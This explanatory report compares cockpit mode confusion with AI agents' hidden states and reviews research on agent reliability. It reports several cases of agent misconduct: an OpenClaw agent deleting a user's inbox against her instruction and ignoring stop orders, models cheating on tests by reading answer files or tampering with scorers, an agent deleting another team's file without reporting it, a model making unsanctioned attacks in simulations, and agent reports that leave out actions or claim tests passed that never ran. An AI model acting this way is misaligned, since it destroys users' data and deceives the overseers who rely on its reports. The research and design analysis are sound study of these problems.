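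A trainee captain was flying beside an instructor who was supervising a trainee for the first time. A third pilot observed from behind them. The crew had to manage the descent without the runway's vertical guidance signal, which was out of service. Five nautical miles out, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. The crew had set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing.

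| Time | What the pilot did | What the automation did | What the pilot believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | Selected "flight level change" | Added thrust and began to climb, because the selected altitude was above the aircraft | The aircraft would descend faster |
| 11:26:29–33 | Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | Switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed | The autothrottle was "always working" |
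| 11:26:38 | Set a target speed of 137 knots | Accepted the number but did nothing to maintain it | The autothrottle would keep the aircraft at 137 knots |
| 11:26:43 | Turned off his flight director, which displays steering guidance | Stayed in HOLD, because the instructor's flight director was still on | Automatic speed control was still available |
| 11:27:15 | Continued down through 500 feet | Left the engines at idle as the speed fell through 137 knots | The autothrottle would add thrust when needed |

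The beliefs come from interviews after the accident. The pilot remembered considering flight level change but not whether he had selected it, so investigators relied on the flight data for that step.

The aircraft was still slowing when it passed through its target speed of 137 knots at 500 feet. By 219 feet it had slowed to 122 knots. The instructor later said that at about 200 feet he had wondered whether the autothrottle was working. He pushed the thrust levers forward about 70 seconds after the switch to HOLD, when the aircraft was already too low and slow to climb away.

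The pilot made two mistakes about the automation. First, when he selected flight level change, he knew which mode he wanted but not what it would do with the altitude selector at 3,000 feet. Second, he didn't know that the autothrottle had switched to HOLD, and he also had a false belief about what it would do in that situation. Only the second mistake is mode confusion in the strict sense. A status display could in principle have corrected it, but he needed to understand the system better to avoid the first.

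HOLD exists partly for convenience. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle before temporarily changing thrust, while HOLD lets them just move the levers. The cockpit displays showed the change to HOLD, but none of the three pilots noticed it. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that this did not surprise the NTSB, which pointed to research showing that pilots often miss mode changes on these displays, especially unexpected ones.

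Lacagnina notes that investigators found similar misconceptions among other Asiana pilots and instructors, and FlightGlobal reported them among other 777 and 787 pilots. Experience with one aircraft can also mislead pilots on another. NASA ASRS, which collects reports of aviation safety incidents, warns that only some autothrottles "wake up" in every mode to protect the aircraft's speed.

The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. If both flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides, the aircraft's manuals did not mention this behavior.

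Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, failing to monitor the airspeed and abandoning the landing too late. Its contributing factors included fatigue and complex automation that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The accident shows how a mode change can remove a protection people are relying on, but it had too many causes to show how much the confusion mattered by itself.

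### Machine and belief as two state machines

Asaf Degani, Michael Heymann and John Rushby helped develop a formal way to look for such problems before an accident. An analyst describes the machine as a state machine, which is a list of states and rules for which events move it from one state to another. The analyst then describes the user's belief about the machine in the same form, runs the two together, and looks for combinations of states in which they disagree.

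Suppose the machine is in state *s* and the user's belief is in state *b*. An event *e* moves the machine to δ(*s*, *e*) and the belief to β(*b*, *e*). If the user can't perceive the event, the belief stays at *b*. Let *p*(*s*) be what the machine will do next and *q*(*b*) what the user expects it to do. Starting from the initial pair of machine and belief states, the analyst follows every possible event and marks each reachable pair in which *p*(*s*) ≠ *q*(*b*). Each marked pair is a possible automation surprise. For large systems, Rushby used a model checker, a program that explores all reachable states automatically.

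In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) analyse an incident that happened to Degani on a rainy night. He had set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He lifted his foot to let the car slow down, but just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into an empty intersection.

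| Event | Cruise control | Driver's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sets the speed | Holds 40 | It is holding 40 |
| Driver presses the gas pedal | Is overridden but still has 40 stored | My foot controls the speed for now |
| Ten miles pass | Is overridden but still has 40 stored | My foot controls the speed, and nothing else does |
| Driver lifts his foot and the car slows to 40 | Holds 40 | The car will keep slowing down |

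The disagreement begins during the ten miles but has no visible effect while the driver's foot is on the pedal. HOLD mode on the 777 was similar. The engines were at idle, as the pilot wanted, and the aircraft behaved as he expected until it needed more thrust.

Andre and Degani also show that even a driver who understands the cruise control perfectly can't tell from its controls what will happen next. The switches look the same whether the system is merely on or is engaged and temporarily overridden. When the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator, the car keeps slowing in the first case but suddenly resumes speed in the second. Andre and Degani therefore require that a user be able to work out the state from the display, without relying on memory. This standard is strict but reasonable for a machine that can stay in a hidden state for ten miles.

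The same method works for a small, invented agent. It has two modes, "ask first" and "act freely". When it asks for permission to delete something, the user can choose "don't ask again", and the harness stores that choice as a rule. Switching modes does not erase the rule, but the user assumes that returning to "ask first" makes the agent ask about everything again.

| Event | Agent's settings | What happens at the next deletion | What the user expects |
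|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts | Ask first, no rule | It asks | It asks |
| User chooses "don't ask again" | Ask first, rule stored | It deletes | It deletes |
| User switches to "act freely" | Act freely, rule stored | It deletes | It deletes |
| User switches back to "ask first" | Ask first, rule stored | It deletes | It asks |

The agent has four possible combinations of mode and rule, and the user has two possible expectations, which makes eight pairs. Five of them are reachable, and the last row of the table is the only reachable pair in which the user's expectation is wrong. Three ordinary choices lead to it. The screen shows "ask first", which makes the mistake harder to notice.

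If the designer changes the harness so that switching back to "ask first" erases the rule, a new search finds no disagreement. But if the analyst adds an event in which the user forgets the rule after a week away, the disagreement returns, even if the user never touches the mode switch. A label such as "ask first, except for deletions" would fix both cases, as long as the user reads it.

The method's main weakness is that the analyst has to assume what the user believes. The search will find every disagreement that follows from that assumption, but it won't show whether real users believe something else.

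### Which states of an agent act as modes

Several parts of a real agent fit the definition of a mode, though products rarely label all of them that way.

| State | What it changes | What can change it | Evidence of user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission setting | Whether the agent asks before it acts | The user, or an employer's settings | Plausible: someone allows more for one job and forgets to switch back |
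| Planning or acting | Whether the agent only proposes work or also does it | The user, sometimes by approving a plan | Plausible: someone means "looks good" as a comment, and the agent starts work |
| Standing allow rules | Which actions skip the permission prompt | An earlier choice by the user | Plausible: the rule outlasts the user's memory of it |
| Remembered or lost instructions | Which limits the model still has in its input | The user, or the harness when it shortens a long conversation | Documented: the OpenClaw inbox deletion |
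| Model version | How the agent interprets the same request | The user or the developer | Plausible: an update changes habits that the user had learned to expect |
| Sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) | Which tools and limits apply to part of the work | The main agent or the harness | Plausible: someone assumes that a limit also applies to the helpers |

The "plausible" entries are inferred from how modes cause trouble in other machines. Documenting one as a user error would require evidence of both the agent's actual state and what the user thought it was. A report that an agent deleted files under a permissive setting is not enough, because the user may have known the setting and misjudged what the agent would delete.

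Some of these states are also more dangerous than others because they can change without any action by the user. A user who changes a permission setting could at least remember doing so, but a shortened conversation or an updated model can change the agent's behaviour on its own, much like the uncommanded mode changes in Sarter and Woods's survey.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In her post, quoted in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026), she said she had told the agent to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

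She explained in a later post, which Willison reproduces, that she had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version so that it all fits into the model's input. During compaction, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

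If she was right, the agent had moved from a "suggest only" mode to an "act" mode without her command. Yue still believed the limit was in force, which is mode confusion. She made a mode error of omission, because she let the agent keep working when she would otherwise have stopped it. The successful test could not have exposed the problem, because the inbox was too small to make the agent compact the conversation. Routine flights had similarly hidden the gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

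Her explanation leaves open why the agent started deleting emails once the limit was gone, instead of continuing to make suggestions. A leftover instruction could explain this. The agent also had files of standing instructions, and another user suggested that one of them might have told it to be proactive. Yue replied, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had removed all the instructions of that kind she could find, but that she might have missed something and had not yet worked that part out.

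Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she objected, either. The screenshot Willison describes shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM, followed by two more orders to stop by 6:03. Compaction shortens older text, so it should not have affected these new messages. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current run of actions, or the model may have received them and carried on. The first problem calls for a stop command that interrupts the run immediately, and the second for one that doesn't depend on the model.

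This is one user's account, and the diagnosis of the cause is her own. It is good evidence of what she had asked for and what she believed, which most incident reports lack. It is weaker evidence of what happened inside the agent, and no evidence of how often compaction removes a limit.

### Where the analogy fails

When the autothrottle on a 777 is in HOLD mode, it always leaves the speed alone, and a pilot who learns this rule can rely on it. An instruction like "suggest only" in a chat message is part of the model's input. The model will usually follow it, but may sometimes not, even while the instruction is still in its input.

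Some agent modes are closer to those of an aircraft. While the agent is planning, a harness can remove every tool that can change files, including any command line that could do so. The agent then can't change files, whatever the model outputs. A user who sees "plan mode" on the screen may not know whether the harness enforces it this way or only tells the model not to change files.

Even a user who correctly understands an enforced mode can predict only part of what the agent will do. In two "act freely" sessions with identical settings, the agent may delete only caches in one and old projects in the other. Repeated runs of the same task can measure this variation. In the formal model, δ would have to return a set of possible next states instead of a single one. The analysis could still prove that the harness never permits a deletion without a prompt, but it couldn't determine which files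 the agent will try to delete.

Designers also give an aircraft a finite set of modes, whereas users can give an agent a new limit with every message, so no state diagram covers every limit a user might express. These limits can also be vague. "Don't action until I tell you to" clearly rules out deleting an email, but perhaps not marking it as read or adding a label.

A user can ask an agent what it is allowed to do, but the answer is only another self-report. If the harness has dropped an instruction that set a limit, the agent may confidently answer that there was no such limit.

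### Which cockpit remedies carry over

Sarter and Woods recommended fewer and simpler modes, though they expected customers' demands for more features to make this difficult. Their advice applies well to an agent's settings. A designer could merge overlapping permission settings or make standing rules expire at the end of a task. The advice helps less with limits that users set in conversation, because setting them is part of how people use an agent.

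A clear display of the current mode, which Andre and Degani regard as the minimum for any machine with several modes, also carries over to agents. An agent's display should include standing rules and important instructions as well as the mode's name. The harness could keep those instructions outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove them, and put them back into the model's input at every step. That would prevent the loss Yue described, although the model could still disobey an instruction. The harness should produce the display from the stored instructions, not from the model's account of them.

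Sarter and Woods also proposed "history" displays that show what the automation has done and what it will do next under the current settings. An agent's past actions are easy to show because the harness records every tool call, but forecasting is much harder because the model hasn't yet chosen its later steps.

Announcing mode changes is useful but unreliable, as when the change to HOLD went unnoticed. Sarter and Woods suggested using sound or touch because pilots' eyes are busy. An agent could similarly send a phone notification when it compacts a conversation or starts a sub-agent, but frequent notifications would soon become easy to ignore.

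A stronger version, which they called "management by consent", requires every member of the team to agree to an input before it takes effect. They doubted its value because automation is supposed to reduce work and constant checking adds to it. A designer of agents could limit this burden by requiring consent only when a change gives the agent more freedom. The harness could tighten a limit immediately, but would have to stop and get consent before removing one.

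Training is harder to transfer to AI agents. In the simulator study, some pilots who could describe the takeoff modes correctly failed to apply that knowledge when they had to abandon a takeoff. Sarter and Woods wanted pilots to practise unusual situations throughout their careers. Few people will practise like this for an agent on their laptop, and an update could make what they learned out of date.

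The NTSB's recommendations suggest another approach, which doesn't depend on the user knowing the mode. The 777's designers had intended its low-speed alert for cruising flight. During the landing it sounded at 124 feet, which left little time to recover. The NTSB called for an alert that accounts for height and engine response time. A harness could likewise pause an agent after an unusual number of deletions, regardless of its mode or the model's instructions. The threshold would need to depend on the task, because 50 deletions may be normal in a cache folder but disastrous in a folder of family photos.

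Sarter and Woods admitted that researchers had barely begun to produce the evidence needed for practical advice on modes. Their proposals are reasonable starting points for agents, but designers would still have to test whether the proposals help users notice a changed limit sooner, and soon enough to stop the agent.

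## Measurements of agents: how much they vary and how much their reports leave out

An agent, unlike an autothrottle in a known mode, may act differently when the user repeats a request, rewords it, or makes it again after an update replaces the model. These differences limit how well anyone can predict what an agent will do. Researchers measure them by running agents many times under controlled conditions.

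### Repeating the same request

Run-to-run variation is how much an agent's actions differ when it gets the same goal in the same situation again. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 research questions. On average, ten runs of the same agent on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions. The runs often diverged early. With Llama, one of the four models, they diverged by the second step on half of the questions.

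*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separately measured how consistently agents chose tools and the arguments they gave those tools, such as a file name or a date. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for using the same arguments. The variation in arguments had no clear effect on whether agents completed the paper's tasks, but it could matter a great deal on a laptop, where the argument of a delete command specifies which folder to delete.

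In a broader test, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. The paper scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is consistent too. Consistency was low for all the models, and two years of new releases had improved overall reliability only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. One of the benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

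Some of the variation comes from sampling. A model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which makes the model pick the most likely text each time, but the agents still varied. Tiny rounding differences on busy servers can change which text is most likely. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains how the agent's loop then magnifies small changes. A slightly different tool result becomes part of the input for the next step, which can lead to a different action, a different result, and so on.

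Removing the randomness doesn't reliably help either. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models that operate a desktop computer. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Cosmetic changes to the screen reduced this share from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model.

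Variation between runs can be a sign that an agent's answer is wrong. When Mehta's agents took at most two different paths in ten runs, they answered 82–87% of questions correctly, compared with 41–65% when they took four or more. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy, but left about four questions in ten unanswered. Running an agent three times is harmless when it only looks things up, but a user can't try a deletion three times. The user could instead ask for three separate plans and compare the folders listed in each. A separate test would be needed to show whether disagreement between plans is an equally good warning.

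### The chance that every run succeeds

Benchmarks usually report the average success rate of a single run, but someone who gives an agent the same chore every week needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original result for GPT-4o, which completed retail tasks in 61% of single runs but succeeded in all eight runs of a task only 25% of the time.

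If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *k* runs all succeed is *pᵏ*. At 90% per run, the chance that eight runs all succeed is about 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

However, success rates differ across the tasks in a benchmark. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds at the rest 80% of the time. Its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is about 58% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.58). This agent is easier to work with than one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, provided the user can tell which half a task belongs to.

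To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If four of five runs succeed and *k* is 3, four of the ten possible groups of three contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 40%.

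Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that comparing it with the single-run success rate reveals solutions a model can produce but does not produce consistently. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best, but not someone whose files could be lost on the first attempt. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores were two to three times lower when an agent had to succeed in all three runs instead of at least one.

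Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this with more repetitions in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and had 18 models attempt each one 20 times with a simulated customer. A program then checked the resulting database for wrong, missing or extra changes.

| Model | Average single run | At least one of 20 runs | All 20 runs |
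|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not given in the summary results | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | not given in the summary results | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Li and colleagues fairly describe these as steep drops in reliability, but the figure for Claude Opus 5 is also reassuring in one way. If it had succeeded 66.5% of the time on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on nearly half, so it was highly dependable on many tasks and failed repeatedly on others. On more than three-quarters of the tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so it is much harder to predict, even though its average success rate is only 15 points lower.

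Many failed runs also ended without an error, after the agent had made valid changes to the database. A user who saw successful tool calls and a normal finish would have had little reason to suspect a failure.

### Rewording the request

Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". They divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the rate on the original wording. The models differed widely in how well they handled paraphrases, although nearly all of them handled deliberately broken tools well. People would probably expect the opposite, since an assistant who can work around a failed database connection seems unlikely to have trouble with a synonym.

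Adding information to a request helps more than just rewording it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote desktop tasks to say explicitly what would count as success. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from requests like "free up space", which leave so much undecided that agents have to make their own choices, and those choices differed between runs. However, the researchers took the missing details from the program that graded the tasks, and users have no such program.

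Explicitly forbidding a behaviour also does not reliably prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dreadnode had 22 models attempt 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. When no rule forbade it, models often looked up published solutions or read the answers from the test's own files. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Each model attempted each exercise only once under each set of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs, so some of those four increases may be ordinary variation between runs, though the overall fall is too large to be explained that way.

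### Changing the model

Differences between models can be much larger than any of these effects. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives each of 20 models a cheating rate, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

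In a scenario much like the laptop example, a user asks the agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of reusable files that several teams share. In one run, the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Even with the same request and tools, how likely this is depends largely on the model.

New versions can raise or lower the odds. Faisal gives a rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. In a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a cybersecurity exercise with some of the model's safeguards turned off. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on outside software projects more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

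Gray Swan's ranking is better for comparing models than for predicting how a model will behave on a particular job. Its researchers wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so a rate of 4.1% does not mean that a model will cheat on 4.1% of a user's own requests. Small gaps between models also mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. As with pass^k, the same average can result from very different patterns. A model with a rate of 20% might cheat in every run of five scenarios and never in the other twenty, or it might cheat in one run out of five in every scenario. A user could learn which tasks to avoid in the first case, but would have to check everything the model did in the second.

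### What thirty clean runs show

Most people judge an agent by how it has worked for them so far. Suppose someone has used an agent to tidy a disk 30 times and nothing has gone wrong. If the agent fails with probability *f* on each run, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − *f*)³⁰. That chance is about 4% for a failure rate of 10%, but 21% for a failure rate of 5%. At 95% confidence, the clean record rules out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

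Roughly, *n* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such runs. At one run a day, this would take ten months, and the developer would probably replace the model before then.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are alike. If 25 of the 30 runs cleared caches and only five involved photos, the five clean photo runs rule out only failure rates above 45% for that kind of task. Similarly, Summer Yue's successful trial on a small inbox, described earlier, was weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large one. The calculation also assumes that the user noticed every failure. If a photo folder disappeared and the user didn't notice, that run would be wrongly counted as clean.

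People still have to guess how an agent will do on tasks they haven't tried, and research on chatbots suggests that they don't always guess well. For *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 judgements from people who had seen what a model got right or wrong and predicted where else it would succeed. The predictions followed consistent patterns, but these did not always match the models' abilities. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to trust it with, because they trusted it with questions it could not answer.

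The models in that study are old, and they answered questions instead of taking actions. The difficulty may well remain, because a model's abilities still vary by task. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, sorted people's comparisons of chatbot answers into 30 types of request and found that the model people preferred depended substantially on the type. The problem is broader for users of agents. Someone who has watched an agent write a clever script might reasonably expect it to recognise that a wedding video is valuable, as a colleague with the same skill would.

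Asking an agent how confident it is helps a little. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after finishing each task. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that they succeeded closer to 80% of the time on tasks they rated at 80%. But even a perfectly calibrated agent may not show users which results to check, because it could rate every task at 80% and succeed on 80% of them. Agents had generally become better at rating their successes higher than their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not noticeably better on the more open-ended research tasks.

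### What agents leave out of their reports

Users who can't predict what an agent will do depend more on finding out what it did, and its own report is usually the easiest place to look. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' reports with their actions in 5,851 coding sessions. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls and came from a public collection that developers had recorded in their own projects, mostly with Claude Code.

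Most sessions leave up to three records: the agent's stated plan, the harness's log of its tool calls, and its self-report. To compare them, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small language model to extract the steps from each plan and the claims from each report. They then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

| Measure | How it works | Result |
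|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to | 90.6% on average |
| Recoverability | A model reads only the report and lists the types of action it implies, and the list gets a score from 0 to 1 for its match with the log | 0.20 on average |
| Divergence | Share of planned steps missing from the log or out of order | 35.7% on average |
| Repair | How closely the report matches the plan, minus how closely it matches the log | Median of zero, positive in 38.7% of sessions |

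Agents therefore mentioned 9.4% of their actions. Much of this low figure follows from how the measure works. Each claim could match only one action, and a typical session had 59 actions and four claims, so the claims in such a session could cover at most 6.8% of the actions, even if one of them was an accurate "I updated all twelve test files". The measure also gives every action equal weight. A report that mentions 50 file reads but leaves out the one deletion scores far better than a report that mentions only the deletion, though the second may tell the user everything important. The log contained 1,148 commands of a kind that is hard to reverse, such as deleting whole folders, and the overall figure doesn't show how many of those the agents mentioned.

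Recoverability partly avoids this problem because the reading model could infer several actions from one claim. It still recovered little, but it was instructed not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A developer who knows that an agent has to read a file before editing it could probably reconstruct more.

Agents' reports had an omission rate only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a short report is almost no help in deciding which sessions to check.

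### Plans, actions and the account afterwards

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps in the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log. Departing from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed the code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). That makes sense, because an agent often has to change its plan when it finds something unexpected in a file. But someone who approves a plan still doesn't know exactly what the agent will do.

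An invented session shows how the last two measures work. An agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. Instead, it reads the file, edits it twice and looks something up online. The longest sequence that the plan and the log share is "read, edit", which covers two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The agent then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both claims fit the plan, but only one fits the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive repair score means the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

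Repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55) across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. Reports matched the log at least as well as they matched the plan when agents had followed their plans, but tended to resemble the plan more than the log when agents had departed furthest from it. A user would therefore be most likely to get a misleading account in the sessions where the plan was a poor guide to what the agent had done.

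Some of this correlation follows from how the scores are calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, the log also contains anything the report shares with the plan, so repair can't be above zero. The result at high divergence is more informative, because nothing in the formula makes those scores positive. But it could partly reflect how the researchers sorted the actions. They classified plans and reports by their wording, and tool calls by the tool or command. If "check the tests" counts as reading in both the plan and the report, but the matching tool call counts as running a command, the session shows divergence and repair even though the agent did what it planned and reported it accurately. The drift towards the plan is plausible, but it needs testing with finer categories.

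Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported. Simple rules could match a claim to an action if the claim named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. To validate the model's judgements, they checked 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model had found support in the log for 67% of them, but the hand check found support for only 36%. The model and the hand check agreed on 56% of the claims, only slightly more than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

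Because of this failure, the study can't show how often agents make false claims. The model judged 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but that figure is unreliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from it, though they consider it a lower bound because the model was too lenient. The hand check doesn't give a usable rate either, because they chose its 99 claims to cover the different verdicts, not to represent all claims. An unsupported claim may also be true. For example, an agent might say the tests pass without having run them, and they might in fact pass.

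The omission figure partly depends on the same model, which matched some of the claims to actions. The model's leniency would make reports look more complete than they were, so correcting it would not raise the 9.4%. The plan measures rely on the extraction of planned steps instead of these judgements. That extraction scored 0.81 out of 1 in its own hand check, above the pass mark of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance.

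In the hand check, one agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files and no command that ran them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended with a command that only displays their status. A user could have caught either unsupported claim by looking for a single command in the log, although people often find traces hard to check. An interface could automatically mark any claim of success for which the log contains no test or other check.

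## Interviews and usability sessions: what users expect and how they keep watch

A log helps users only if they open it and know what to look for. Researchers learn what users expect of agents, and how closely they watch them, by interviewing users or sitting with them while they work. These studies are small, but researchers can notice a misunderstanding as it happens and ask the user about it.

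### First sessions with an agent

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Most used chatbots often. In a one-hour video call, each person did two tasks with OpenAI's Operator or with Manus, two commercial agents that can control a web browser. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and working out how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud, and the interviewer asked what they thought was happening and what they expected next.

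Most people managed their tasks, which the researchers had chosen partly because the agents could do them. They still ran into five kinds of difficulty:

- They didn't know what the agent could do or how much to tell it. Some typed only the first step, planning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job.
- Agents acted as if they already had the user's trust. Operator asked for account logins before it had produced anything, and one person complained that the agent had never asked whether they wanted one bed or two.
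- People wanted different amounts of involvement. Some wanted to shape every slide and others wanted a finished set, but the agents generally worked as if everyone wanted the finished set.
- Communication took effort in both directions. Progress logs buried the important steps among routine ones, and people struggled to put their own preferences into words. Choosing a flight, for example, could depend on air miles, the number of stops and the time of day all at once.
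- Agents often failed to recognise that they were stuck or wrong. Operator kept circling on slide-making websites it could not control, and Manus recommended courses that did not exist.

Operator sometimes asked users to "take over" the browser, meaning that they should log in to Google Slides and then hand control back. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one said, "You're throwing the job back at me." This resembles mode confusion, but the misunderstanding was about whose turn it was rather than about a setting.

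Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message. Some people blamed their own computer or their own ignorance, and one later said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Others asked for a pause button, but that would not have helped the person who didn't know the agent was failing.

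Participants nevertheless liked the agents. On the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, average ratings ranged from 69.8 to 90.6 depending on the task and the agent. Some people praised an agent even when the task had failed, so the scores are weak evidence that people understood what the agents were doing. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of the enthusiasm, but they consider both the enthusiasm and the difficulties genuine. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether participants would have done better without an agent. Some of the specific faults may be gone now that OpenAI has merged Operator into ChatGPT.

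### What experienced users expect

Petridis and colleagues studied early adopters who wrote one project brief for a colleague and one for an AI. They expected much less of an AI's judgement than of a colleague's. One participant assumed that an AI "will just steamroll right ahead" and wondered how to make it stop. In the brief for the AI, this participant required a report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, and told it to ask for help whenever it was uncertain. The participant's brief for the colleague contained none of these rules.

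The professionals also saw some advantages in an AI. They could give it thousands of files without worrying about wasting its time, and they did not have to motivate it or maintain a working relationship. Ideally, it would also be as willing as a colleague to question an unclear goal before starting work.

Both groups wanted agents to ask more questions. The novices realised this when an agent planned a trip or designed slides without asking about their preferences, while the professionals expected this and wrote rules to prevent it. Experience with AI probably explains some of the difference, but the professionals were also planning much longer projects, and they never tested whether an agent would follow the rules in their briefs.

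### Regret over an email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested whether people's trust in an agent depends on the task. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech do five tasks with OpenClaw, the same agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated several statements from 1 to 5.

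| Task | The agent succeeded | I trusted it | It should ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
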